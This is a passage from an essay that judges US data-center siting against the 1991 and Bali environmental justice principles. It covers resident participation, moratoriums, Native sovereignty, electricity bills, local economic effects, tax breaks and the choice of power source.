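The scale measures power, while Principle 7 also specifies timing, with five stages from needs assessment to evaluation. Washington State (2022) used these stages in its draft environmental justice principles, which call for government and communities to share power at each stage. But the state's data centers need separate approvals for zoning, water, energy and air, a process that Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered told Inside Climate News happens in a "really piecemeal way." The zoning board considers land use and the air agency considers emissions, but no official is responsible for assessing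 whether the region needs the data center, so residents have no needs assessment in which to be equal partners.

### What US residents get

Residents have the most influence in local zoning decisions. They have no formal veto and can only comment, but the officials who decide are often elected and can refuse a rezoning request. In August 2025, the planning board of Monroe County, Georgia, declined to recommend rezoning 900 mostly wooded acres for a data center. A week later, the county commissioners gave residents the result they wanted by voting unanimously against the change (Blankenship 2025, Georgia Public Broadcasting).

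That influence disappears if the land already has the right zoning. In Imperial County, California, officials treated a data center of nearly a million square feet as already allowed by the site's industrial zoning, so it needed no public environmental review. The neighboring city of Imperial sued to require one.

Residents have less say over an air permit than over a rezoning vote. SCDES, South Carolina's environmental agency, describes the usual practice in its account of a proposed gas plant in Colleton County. Staff consider every comment before the final decision and then publish a response. Residents can comment and are consulted a little, but if a plant meets the legal limits, the regulator generally has to issue the permit, however many people object.

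An environmental review gives residents information but no right to refuse a project. In June 2026 a court ruled that the review for a data center in Faribault, Minnesota, did not comply with the law, according to *Data Centers*, a page by the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit that has sued over several such reviews. After such a ruling, the city usually has to study the project properly and may then approve the same project. These rulings can still affect a project, as in Chile, where Google started its Cerrillos plan over after a court ordered a reassessment.

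Confidentiality can keep residents from even learning about a project. The Minnesota group says that cities and developers in the state have used nondisclosure agreements to hide proposals. In July 2025 the city council of North Mankato voted on a review of a 4-million-square-foot "technology park." The review did not mention data centers, but a lawyer for the group, Luke Norquist, noticed that its traffic analysis used the land use code for data centers. City staff told him they had no data center project before them. Days later, city records showed that they were pursuing one on that land. The project later stalled, and the group dropped its lawsuit.

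Residents could comment on the North Mankato review, so the city could say it had held a public process. But they could not comment usefully on the building's water use because its purpose was secret, so the process hardly counts as notice under Principle 7.

### The OpenAI campus in Georgia

A larger dispute over secrecy is under way in Effingham County, near Savannah. OpenAI's plan for a $20 billion campus there, called Project Camellia, became public on 22 July 2026 and surprised many residents. The county had already approved it by the time officials held an open house the next day, according to The Current (2026), a local newsroom. OpenAI had flown county officials to its site in Abilene, Texas. Commissioner Roger Burdette, who went on the trip, told angry voters, "You should trust us on this," and said he had been skeptical about noise and jobs until he saw the site.

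Burdette's trip may have made him better informed than most people at the open house. It also shows that the company and the commissioners carried out the needs assessment, discussing whether the campus was a good idea, and that residents only learned the result.

Three lawsuits followed:

- On 2 September, three residents challenged the zoning change that let data centers into the county's industrial areas, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). They say the county skipped a public hearing, as Lee (2026), in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*, reported.
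- On 21 September, another group of plaintiffs accused the county's development authority of breaking the state's open-meetings and public-records laws. In late October they asked the judge to void the land deal without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026).
- In November, three residents accused OpenAI and local officials of fraud and civil racketeering and asked for damages, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026).

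The first two cases are about procedure, so they could succeed even if the campus would harm nobody. If the plaintiffs win, the county could hold the missing hearing, or the authority could vote again in public, and either could reach the same decision as before. The delay would give residents bargaining power, but Georgia law would not make them partners in the decision. The racketeering claim is much more ambitious, because the plaintiffs will have to prove dishonesty as well as haste.

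### Federal policy from 1994 to 2025

Executive Order 12898, which President Clinton signed on 11 February 1994, directed each federal agency to identify and address disproportionately high health and environmental effects of its programs on minority and low-income people. It also directed agencies to improve public participation and access to information. But the order gave nobody a right to sue, and it did not apply to county zoning boards. On the scale above, it encouraged consultation but did not guarantee it.

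President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, through an order aimed mainly at diversity programs. On 23 July 2025 he signed another to speed federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. The July order directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which exempt types of projects from detailed study under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also promoted building on contaminated and federal land.

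The revocation removed a duty to look at who would be harmed, and the second order reduces the number of studies on which residents could comment. Supporters can fairly object that most of these reviews were slow and that residents rarely changed the result, but this is as much a reason to improve the reviews as to do fewer of them. A faster process would be of little use to residents near a large gas plant if it gave them no information.

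Neither order took zoning away from local governments. With less federal review, county commissions and zoning boards have become the main place where residents can object. This limits what residents can achieve, because local officials have little say over federal land. Mahoney's *After a white town rejected a data center* reports that the administration has chosen a former nuclear weapons complex at Savannah River, South Carolina, as one of four flagship sites for AI data centers and energy projects. A county that can refuse a private campus may be unable to refuse one there.

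### The 2026 moratoriums

Some governments have responded by pausing approvals. The widest pause is New York's one-year halt on large data centers, which began in July 2026. The city councils of Seattle and Spokane had already passed year-long moratoriums. All three should expire by July 2027 unless officials extend them.

Thirteen of South Carolina's 46 counties have enacted data center moratoriums since January, six of them in September alone, and at least two more were considering one (OToole, 2026, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*). Each new moratorium leaves developers with fewer places to apply, which gives the remaining counties a reason to pass their own.

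A moratorium is a temporary veto that a government holds, so residents who want one have to persuade the same officials who might otherwise approve the project. A moratorium comes closest to the 1991 Principles when officials use the pause to do the needs assessment that usually does not happen.

DeKalb County, in metropolitan Atlanta, did some of this. It stopped taking applications, drafted rules that would keep large campuses in industrial areas, and held town halls, one of which drew more than 400 people, according to Rocha (2026), in *Data center 'gold rush' pits local officials' hunt for new revenue*. Capital B, a newsroom that covers Black communities, reported that the county later rejected a million-square-foot project in Ellenwood after organized opposition. About half of DeKalb's residents are Black, so the case is some evidence that white counties aren't the only ones that can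 refuse. But DeKalb is also large and urban, with a big staff and many other employers, which may have made refusal easier.

Refusing a data center can be expensive for a town. Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers, and Hexa Builders, a developer whose application it had denied, sued local officials for $300 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). Hexa says the township violated its rights to equal protection and free speech, and the case is now in federal court. Even if the claim fails, the township will have to pay lawyers, and officials in a poorer place might approve a project to avoid a similar lawsuit.

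### From Georgia to Colleton County

The best-known example of a project moving to a community with less political power is in Colleton County, South Carolina. Mahoney (2026) writes in *Residents Stopped a Data Center* that after a majority-white county in Georgia blocked a data center, the developer, Eagle Rock Partners, proposed a similar one in Colleton, where the share of Black residents is nearly twice as high.

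The first half of that account needs a correction, because Jones County, Georgia, never formally rejected the project. Eagle Rock and an engineering firm, Thomas & Hutton, applied on 25 September 2025 to rezone 634 acres there, according to 41NBC's *Opposition to proposed Jones County data center continues to grow*. Residents organized against it. The company withdrew without giving a reason on 20 October, the day of the planning board's vote, according to Warnke (2025) in *Jones County data center halted after developers withdraw*.

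Monroe County, Georgia, did formally reject a data center proposal, and DeSmog's *Developers Push Huge Server Farm in Another Rural Georgia County* reports that Thomas & Hutton represented that project too. Eagle Rock may not have been involved. Some accounts seem to mix up events in the two counties.

It is also uncertain whether the project moved at all. The timing is consistent with a move, because Colleton's council changed its zoning rules in November and Eagle Rock applied there soon afterward. But the company was pursuing several sites at once, and had won approval for another data center in Twiggs County, Georgia, in September, before it applied in Jones County. Colleton could have been the next planned site rather than a replacement. Dated land agreements or emails would show which, but the company has not published any.

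About 57 percent of Colleton's residents are white and 35 percent are Black, so it is not majority-Black either, although Capital B has called it that. The county average may be misleading, as it was in Southaven, because several Black churches stand near the site, one within sight of it.

The procedural complaint is much stronger. Nolan (2025) reports in *ACE Basin Data Center Draws Ire at Zoning Appeals Meeting* that in November 2025 the council let the zoning appeals board grant data centers a "special exception" on rural land, so a single vote of that board could have approved the project. Eagle Rock then applied to build nine buildings on 859 acres, with a demand of 1,000 megawatts. Many of the people who packed a church meeting on 16 December had heard of the plan only a week earlier. A pastor whose church overlooked the land learned of it from an environmental activist.

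Hundreds of people came to the board's meeting on 18 December, and its chairman, Sam Bethay, postponed the vote. The council replaced him the next month when his term expired, according to Nolan's *ACE Basin Data Center Drama*. Bethay, an engineer, reportedly thought the county's plan made no provision for data centers. Council members were entitled to choose a new chairman, but doing so in the middle of the dispute made the hearing look like a formality.

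On 9 January 2026 two residents sued the county. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Landowners sue Colleton County over data center ordinance* (2026) reports that their lawyers argued that the ordinance violated state law, the county's comprehensive plan and its own zoning code. The county settled on 5 October and agreed to ban data centers from most of its part of the ACE Basin, a largely undeveloped watershed, including the land Eagle Rock had wanted.

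The people of Colleton therefore went from almost no notice to something close to a veto in less than a year, without any legal right to refuse. A nonprofit law firm was willing to take their case, the council had apparently cut corners, and conservationists had spent decades protecting the famous wetland. A community beside an ordinary industrial park would have had the same grievance under Principle 7 but a much weaker lawsuit.

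The settlement also shifted the question of where to build data centers to other parts of the county. Three weeks earlier, county leaders had approved zoning measures that allow data centers farther north, according to WTMA's *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north* (2026). Two power companies still plan a $5 billion gas plant on the Edisto River in the county. The Southern Environmental Law Center has estimated that the plant's pollution could add more than $30 million to local health care costs. At the state's public hearing on 20 October, residents could comment on the plant but not block it.

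### How separate vetoes move a project

Colleton's residents succeeded, so their case does not prove that burdens always end up with whoever is least able to refuse. The logic of the problem is sound all the same. Suppose a developer has a list of counties and applies to each in turn until one accepts. The chance that the project ends up in the third county is

(chance the first refuses) × (chance the second refuses) × (chance the third accepts).

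If the first two counties each have an 80 percent chance of refusing and the third, which is poorer, has a 30 percent chance, the third county's chance of becoming the host is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 percent. It is the most likely host even though it was the developer's last choice. The table compares this case with two others, in percent.

| Chance of refusal in each county | Built in first | Built in second | Built in third | Not built |
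|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 and 30 percent | 20 | 16 | 45 | 19 |
| 80 percent in all three | 20 | 16 | 13 | 51 |
| 50 percent in all three | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When all three counties are equally able to refuse, the third is the least likely host. But about half of such projects never get built, which is what the industry fears. A developer who expects refusals can offer cleaner power, less water use or more money. If that cuts the chance of refusal to 50 percent in each county, the project gets built seven times out of eight, usually in the county that suits it best. These numbers are invented, and real refusals are not independent, since a county often learns from its neighbor's campaign.

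Giving every county the same legal right would not be enough. Colleton and Jones counties both had zoning boards and public meetings. A rule against displacement also has to make counties more equally able to use that right.

One rule would address most of the problem. No local government could approve a large data center until a fixed period, perhaps six months, after the developer had published its identity, its expected use of water and power, its planned generators, and every place where it had withdrawn a similar application or lost a vote. The developer would pay into a fund that residents could use to hire their own lawyer and engineer. The developer would also have to offer each new host at least the best terms it had offered an earlier one, so that it could not save money by moving to a county that bargained badly. Emission limits would be the same everywhere, applying 1991 Principle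 4, on universal protection.

In Colleton, this rule would have given the pastor six months' notice instead of a phone call, and the council would have received the objections from Jones County along with the application. A poor county could still have accepted a project because it needed the money. Under the principle of self-determination, it should be free to do so, provided that people there know what they are agreeing to and can refuse.

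States could adopt such a rule, but one state's law may not reach a project that moves to another, as the Colleton project may have done. South Carolina could still require developers to disclose refusals in other states. Uniform limits and terms would require an act of Congress, but current federal policy is to remove steps from the process.

Timing can also keep a state rule from applying to a project. Georgia reviewed the regional impact of large developments but paused these reviews for data centers for several months in 2025. Twiggs County approved Eagle Rock's project in September, during the pause. A company representative told the commissioners that waiting "would kill" the project. In November, a state panel formally added data centers to the list of projects that need a review.

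### Native nations

Native nations come closest to having the rights in Bali Principle 21, because US law gives some force to the sovereignty that 1991 Principle 11 and Bali Principle 20 affirm. A federally recognized nation governs its own reservation, and a county generally cannot zone land that the federal government holds in trust for the nation. A developer needs the nation's agreement before building there, which is prior consent in the full sense. The nation's control is incomplete, though, because federal officials must also approve many leases.

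A nation's position is much weaker outside its reservation. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, in western New York, has opposed a large data center planned for an industrial park beside its territory. The nation could refuse the same building on its own land, but next door it has to rely on comments, consultation and lawsuits like any other neighbor. The second half of Bali Principle 20 affirms a right to protection against "any action or conduct" that may degrade Indigenous territories, wherever it takes place. If this were law, the Seneca would have a claim against noise, light or groundwater loss caused by projects outside their borders. Principle 11 alone would give them such a claim only if a treaty protected the resource.

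Other Native nations have sought data centers, for revenue or to use their own electricity. Principle 5 of the 1991 Principles affirms the self-determination of all peoples, which supports a nation's right to approve such a project, though campaigners might object that it conflicts with Principle 6 or with the demand in Principle 17 to consume less. A nation whose consent counted only when it refused would have no real authority. Outsiders can still fairly ask for the same emission controls as anywhere else, because the exhaust crosses the reservation's boundary.

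Sovereignty also does not determine who speaks for the nation. A tribal council can sign a lease that many citizens oppose. In Chile, the Lickan Antay council and some of its elders disagreed over lithium. An outside court or campaign group that tried to settle such a dispute would override the self-government it meant to defend. Citizens can still ask their council for early information and a part in the decision, as Principle 7 demands of other governments.

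### What would show that participation changes outcomes

People who value participation for its own sake don't need evidence that it improves outcomes. But campaigners usually also claim that communities with more say end up with less pollution, and nobody has shown this for data centers.

Public participation can matter in individual cases. In Twiggs County, a resident discovered that the planned site could host cryptocurrency mining and told the commissioners, who got the developer to rule it out. The comment had a useful but small effect. When residents sued to overturn the approval, the county denied that they "have a substantial interest in the zoning decision."

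Information seems to help too. Because Twiggs County decided during Georgia's pause, the public had no figures for the project's floor area or water use. A later proposal in Forsyth, a city of about 4,300 in Monroe County, went through the review, and the developer had to estimate the project's water use. The estimate was 1.5 million gallons a day, or about 350 gallons per resident. Monroe County officials cited the figure and warned that the city had struggled to supply its existing customers as recently as 2025.

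Comparing refusals with approvals would not prove much, because places that organize well tend to get both more participation and better terms. Participation would look effective even if the better terms came entirely from money and lawyers. Georgia's pause offers a better test, because the state changed the rules for every county at once. Researchers could compare data centers that came before county boards during the pause with those that came after November 2025, in counties of similar income and size. The state describes the review as a way for local governments to communicate, not as a power to refuse, so the test would isolate the effect of information.

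Researchers would record whether officials approved each proposal, what limits officials set on water, noise and generators, and how early residents learned of it. For each refused or withdrawn project, they would then find where the developer applied next and record who lived near that site.

If reviewed projects went ahead with tighter limits, participation would have reduced harm. If more of them failed and then reappeared in poorer counties with the same generators, participation would have protected only the people who had it. If neither the limits nor the locations changed, residents would still have the right to participate set out in Principle 7, but campaigners could not promise that using it would make the air cleaner.

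## Who gains and who pays: bills, jobs, taxes and useful AI

Residents who have a real say over a data center still have to judge whether it is worth having. 1991 Principle 12 calls for fair access to resources, and Bali Principle 12 calls for affordable energy, so both texts also treat who gains as a question of justice. The evidence suggests that data centers usually make a county's economy bigger, but it does not show that most residents end up better off.

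### Household electricity bills

A data center can lower its neighbors' bills if the grid has capacity to spare. The cost of a utility's lines and plants changes little with the amount of power customers use, so a large new customer helps pay for them. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion and sells 10 million megawatt-hours at $100 each. If a data center buys 2 million more and adds $120 million in costs, the average price falls to about $93.

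Until recently, data center growth seems to have lowered household electricity prices slightly. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that from 2015 to 2024, every 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Developers prefer places where they expect cheap power, so data centers could appear to cause low prices. The researchers tried to remove that bias with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences where data centers go but should not otherwise affect prices. They warn that a supply shortage could reverse the result.

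*AI for AI* (2026) explains why it might. Demand grew modestly in those years, and the grid had underused plants. In the paper's model, each new plant lowers the price its owner earns from its other plants, so owners eventually stop building even though data centers keep arriving. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) found that counties where data center floor space grew also added generating capacity. But a 2.7-fold increase in floor space was associated with only 2 or 3 extra megawatts in the same county, and in the Northeast the relationship was negative.

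Spare capacity has become expensive in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every buyer pays the auction price, so a forecast of more data centers raises costs for households too. According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, data center demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46 percent of the total. Much of that money goes to the owners of existing plants.

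In the first half of 2026, this effect accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, which is close to the US average, would pay about $111 more if its supplier passed on the whole amount. According to Utility Dive (2026), the monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices. The $11.11 is less than a third of the $38 increase in the wholesale cost over a year. Most of the rest came from energy prices, which jumped in January and February.

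In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the bill to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that companies had yet to build, Utility Dive reported. Customers will start paying in June 2027 whether or not those data centers open.

Customers also share the cost of new power lines. Lapp (2026), the people's counsel who represents Maryland's utility customers, counted $22 billion of PJM projects that he says are overwhelmingly for data center growth. Maryland's customers bear $2 billion of that, although the state has few data centers to help pay. Lapp is an advocate with a complaint before federal regulators. Reliability alone would hardly justify that much spending now, though PJM could reply that new lines make the grid more reliable for everyone.

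Full-cost tariffs and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge may miss the larger cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a study of Texas, found that this growth adds more to household bills through the wholesale market than through grid upgrades. A developer could pay for every wire and substation it needs and still raise its neighbors' electricity prices. The PJM monitor proposes a separate auction in which data centers buy their own capacity. That would address the capacity charge directly but would not stop data centers from bidding up the price of energy.

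Regulators must also ensure that utilities pass on any savings to customers. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of proposing rates based on new costs but old, lower sales figures. In the example above, the utility would divide $1.12 billion by the old 10 million megawatt-hours and charge $112 per megawatt-hour. With actual sales of 12 million megawatt-hours, it would collect $224 million more than its costs.

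### Jobs, wages and house prices

The most detailed study of local economies is by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. They compared about 3,100 US counties between 1995 and 2020. Companies tend to build in counties that are already growing, so a simple comparison would credit data centers with growth that was coming anyway. The researchers instead predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to the nearest long-haul fiber-optic node and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied these by the growth of data center revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States, which no US county controls. Then they estimated β in

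change in outcome = β × predicted change in the log of cumulative data center revenue.

The table gives the effect by 2020 of having roughly 2.7 times as much cumulative revenue (one extra log unit). The last column compares only counties within the same state.

| Outcome | All counties | Within states |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, could be chance |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
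| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3%, could be chance |
| Number of businesses | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Tax returns filed | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Total wages on tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| House price index, relative to 1995 | +17.7 points | +13.6 points |

Total wages and the number of tax returns rose by the same percentage in the main estimate, which suggests that the county gained earners but that average pay did not rise. Within states, however, wages per return rose by about 1.4 percent. By 2020, the effect on construction jobs had also faded to less than an eighth of its 2005 size.

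House prices rose by more than total employment or wages did. The main estimate implies that a house worth $100,000 in 1995 gained an extra $17,700 in value by 2020. This benefits families that own their homes but raises costs for those that rent or hope to buy, so it tends to widen the gap between them.

The effect on electricity prices is harder to interpret. The published estimate is 0.009, which looks like a rise of 0.9 percent but is probably 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The researchers used a transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but barely changes small ones, such as a price of $0.10. The average change in their price data, 0.038, also suggests the unit is dollars, because US prices rose by nearly 4 cents over the 25 years and a rise of only 4 percent is implausible. If this reading is right, a household using 10 megawatt-hours would pay about $90 more a year.

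When counties in the same state are compared, the effect on electricity prices almost disappears. Data centers may have gone to states where prices were rising for other reasons. Or neighboring counties may share a utility and therefore the cost, so comparing them would hide the effect. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* reaches the opposite conclusion, so the effect before 2020 is unsettled. The PJM figures are firmer evidence about what is happening now.

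College towns would probably have prospered after 1980 even without servers, so relying on them may exaggerate the gains. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues instead measured where terrain made fiber routes cheap and where a data center could connect to the fiber. These measures do not predict how counties fared before data centers spread, which suggests they avoid the problem. With them, employment, wages and house prices still rose, the electricity effect appeared only later, and withdrawals from public water supplies also increased.

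Other estimates are similar in size. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found that private employment grew by 4 to 5 percent in the five to six years after a county landed its first large data center, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact of data centers*. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) revised their findings as the sample grew, so the range is provisional. Few of these jobs are in the data centers themselves. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 on-site jobs.

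The averages may also overstate the gains from planned projects. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that the gains are largest where the local economy is already urban and developed. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, where contractors and parts suppliers are more likely to come from elsewhere.

### Tax breaks in Virginia

Tax revenue is often the strongest local argument for a data center, but the government that gives the tax break is often not the one that collects the revenue. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which the state legislature's auditors valued at nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2023. Virginia's counties tax the same equipment as property every year, and Loudoun County, which has the densest cluster of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars that way. Loudoun's residents get better services or lower tax rates,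 while people across Virginia share the loss of sales tax.

Whether the state loses overall depends on how many companies would have come without the exemption. Suppose Virginia waives $50 million for a typical project and collects $20 million from it in other taxes. The state gains $20 million from each project that came because of the exemption and loses $50 million on each that would have come anyway, so it breaks even only if the exemption attracted about 71 percent of the projects. That share would be hard to reach, because companies also choose Virginia for its fiber and its customers.

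Maryland has a similar mismatch. According to the industry's own study, data centers there generated $646 million in state and local taxes in 2023, about four times the $160 million a year that Lapp says Maryland's customers will pay for new power lines. But those lines mostly serve data centers in other states, so Maryland's customers would be paying even if Maryland had none.

### What "gross" means in the $25 billion

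Muller's estimate of the damage from data centers' electricity in 2025, $24.6 billion, is similar in scale to these sums. It would be about $33 billion if the servers ran harder than he assumed. He calls the total "gross" because he does not subtract what power companies pay to reduce pollution or buy permits. If a plant buys a $20 allowance to emit a ton of carbon dioxide that does $190 of harm, the gross damage is $190 and the net damage is $170. He also does not subtract the benefits of jobs, taxes or the computing itself, so the total alone cannot show whether data centers are worth having.

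Virginia's data centers cause $4.3 billion of the damage, and the state's data-processing industry paid its workers and owners about $4.8 billion in 2024. The two amounts are close, but most of the damage falls on people outside Virginia. In North Dakota, the damage is 15 times the industry's local earnings.

AI's part of the national total is about $3.7 billion, if it uses the 15 percent of data centers' energy that Muller assumed.

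### Environmental benefits with measurements behind them

AI can reduce environmental damage as well as cause it. In 2016 Google reported that a system from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40 percent. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model published in 2023, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 test measures. Better forecasts help grid operators predict wind power and help towns prepare for storms. Also in 2023, American Airlines pilots used AI predictions to avoid air where planes leave heat-trapping contrails. On 70 test flights, they cut contrails by 54 percent while burning 2 percent more fuel.

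These systems are small and specialized. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, so its success does little to justify a gigawatt campus that mostly runs chatbots and coding agents. A company that wants credit for the environmental uses of AI should say how much of its computing goes to those uses.

Another weakness of pollution monitoring is that it reduces pollution only if someone acts on the measurements. In Southaven, satellites recorded the rise in nitrogen dioxide while the turbines kept running.

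### A tool for residents near data centers

Some researchers have built AI tools for residents. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, describe a system that combines a map of US data centers and county statistics with a chatbot that cites its sources and lists the evidence it lacks. Users can also have two AI characters, an "Environmental Advocate" and a "Corporate Executive," debate the same documents, and then read a summary of where they differ.

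The team first tested the system on 21 questions, using another AI model as the judge. The retrieved documents supported 98 percent of its factual claims, or 91 percent according to a stricter judge. When the researchers withheld evidence, the system flagged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. The Corporate Executive was less reliable. It left out evidence that went against its assigned priorities and made claims that the sources did not support. One was that data centers use recycled water for cooling, a dangerous mistake in a town worried about its wells.

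Next, 15 volunteers without expertise played residents preparing for a town hall. Each spent eight minutes examining a proposed data center in each of three counties, once with only the map and documents, once with a simple chatbot added, and once with the full system. The researchers counted how often volunteers checked a claim, and found 21 times with the full system, 12 with the simple chatbot and 5 with only the map and documents. But volunteers drew on local knowledge, such as residents' testimony, less often with the full system (47 times) than with the simple chatbot (74) or only the map and documents (71). Some trusted the map's statistics because they looked official, and one called the AI characters "stock character[s]."

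The test was small, and none of the volunteers would be affected by the outcome. It shows that a tool like this may help people question evidence, but not that it would get them better terms. The tool's library is also weighted toward companies, with 77 corporate reports and only 44 public comments. The researchers acknowledge these problems and write that EJAI "does not change who decides where a data center is built." The volunteers mostly wanted facts that no chatbot could retrieve, including each site's water use, its effect on the grid and its tax arrangements.

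### Why a global benefit does not pay a neighborhood

Economists sometimes approve a project if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Muller's comparison of AI's damage with its possible contribution to output is roughly a test of this kind, and AI probably passes it. But a project can pass even if the winners never compensate the losers, who are then left worse off.

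People in south Memphis and Seattle get the same benefit from a chatbot, but only the Memphis residents live downwind of the turbines. That benefit cannot compensate them for the exhaust, because they would have the chatbot even if the turbines stood elsewhere or had proper controls. Under 1991 Principle 9, compensation has to be something extra for the people who bear the extra burden, such as cleaner air, health care or money.

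A good argument against compensating every small nuisance is that everyone puts up with something that benefits others. One town hosts the airport, another the power station, and over time most people gain more than they lose. But this works only if the burdens are spread among different places, and it fails for places that already have a refinery, a power plant and a truck depot.

The same reasoning applies between countries. A flood forecast that saves lives in Bangladesh is a benefit, but it reduces what a computing company owes there for its carbon emissions only if the company provided the forecast, and only by what the forecast is worth to the people those emissions harm.

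### Power and computing in poorer countries

Many people in poorer countries object more to having no data centers than to hosting them. The database that Alvarez and colleagues used lists nearly 13,000 sites in 131 countries, and about a third of the world's countries have none listed. Governments in poorer countries argue that a country without its own computing will depend on foreign companies to set prices, make rules on its citizens' data, and build systems that work in its languages.

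A data center's location alone does not determine who can use or control its computing. A clinic in Malawi can use a model that runs in Ireland, and a foreign-owned data center in Malawi might serve only customers abroad. Google's planned site in Cerrillos would have used a lot of water in Santiago without giving Chileans any control over the computing. The argument for building locally is strongest when local universities, companies or governments can own or at least direct the computing.

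Electricity is the more urgent shortage. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Giving each of them 100 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for lights, a phone and a fan, would take 60 terawatt-hours, or an eighth of what the world's data centers used in 2025. That is a modest amount, but switching off servers in Virginia would not deliver any of it to Malawi, which needs power lines, power plants and investors.

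Bali Principle 12 can support building a data center in such a country. A customer that buys power day and night makes it easier to borrow money for a new solar farm. It also shares the cost of lines that can later reach villages, in the same way that spreading fixed costs lowers a US utility's average price. The principle can equally support restraint if the country already has blackouts. A data center that can pay more than households may take power they need and worsen the shortage, while its owner's backup generators keep it running.

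The right in Bali Principle 12 belongs to people who need affordable energy, so a government that cites it to justify a data center should have to show that new supply will come before the data center and that households will keep their power during a shortage. Bali Principle 11 would also favor locally controlled renewable plants over imported gas. In rich countries, where nearly everyone has electricity, Principle 12 gives computing companies no comparable support. There it applies to households that cannot afford their bills.

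### The accounts that would settle it

Much of this dispute lasts because the people with the figures keep them private. *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts* (Kneese and Strubell, 2025) calls for clear standards for measuring and reporting AI's use of energy and other resources. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* describes data centers as among the least transparent industrial water users, and says their reports rarely distinguish between water taken from local supplies and water used to generate their electricity.

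These are the accounts that would have to be public:

| Account | Who has the figures | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the lines and plants each data center requires, and what it pays toward them | Utilities and grid operators | Whether other customers subsidize it |
| Forecast demand beside the demand that arrived | Utilities and grid operators | Whether households paid for data centers nobody built |
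| Taxes paid and taxes waived, for each site and each level of government | States, counties and companies | Whether the public gained, and which public |
| Jobs by wage, length and the worker's home county | Developers and contractors | Whether residents got the work |
| Monthly electricity, water and on-site emissions for each site | Operators | What the neighbors and the watershed bear |
| Share of computing by purpose | AI companies | How much of the load the useful applications need |
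| Payments to residents for harm | Operators and governments | Whether any of the gains reached the people who paid |

Operators will object that publishing monthly power figures would reveal their capacity to competitors. A regulator could publish the figures a year late, which would protect most of their commercial value and still let residents check the promises. Hiding tax breaks and utility subsidies is much harder to justify, because the public pays for them.

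## Whether the statements can serve as a working standard

A county planner who had all those accounts would still need a standard to judge them by. The 1991 Principles and the Bali Principles are candidates because campaigners already cite them against data centers. But both are declarations, which may be hard to apply when a planner has to choose among projects that all do some harm.

### One data center, four power sources

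Suppose a company plans a data center that draws 300 megawatts around the clock, or about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year. It could burn gas on site, pay for a new nuclear plant, buy power from existing large dams, or build wind and solar farms with batteries. This choice is a good test of the statements because, according to Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), the pollution that data centers add depends largely on how companies power them.

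Nearly 60 US data centers plan to build their own gas plants, according to The Jersey Vindicator. An efficient plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so this one would add about a million tons a year, along with nitrogen oxides. The aim of Bali Principle 2 is to eliminate greenhouse gases, and a new plant that may run for 30 years works against it. Under 1991 Principle 4, the objection depends on the exhaust controls and who lives downwind. A well-controlled plant far from any homes might satisfy that principle but would still fail Bali Principle 2.

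A nuclear plant would emit almost no carbon dioxide, so it does well under Bali Principle 2, but it conflicts with the moratorium in Bali Principle 10 and with the ban on producing radioactive materials in 1991 Principle 6. Supplying this data center would leave roughly six or seven tons of spent fuel a year, which is far less than a million tons of carbon dioxide but stays dangerous for thousands of years. Microsoft's *Accelerating the addition of carbon-free energy* describes a contract that will let an 835-megawatt plant in Pennsylvania reopen. The Bali coalition's moratorium on construction would not cover that plant, but its call to phase out nuclear power worldwide would.

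Existing dams comply with Bali Principle 10, which opposes only the construction of large hydroelectric schemes. But their output is limited. If the data center buys hydropower that households used before, and the households' utility replaces it with gas, emissions rise by the same million tons elsewhere. The company would comply with the moratorium without any benefit to the climate. Few large dams are "locally controlled and low-impact," as Bali Principle 11 calls for, and some flooded Indigenous land.

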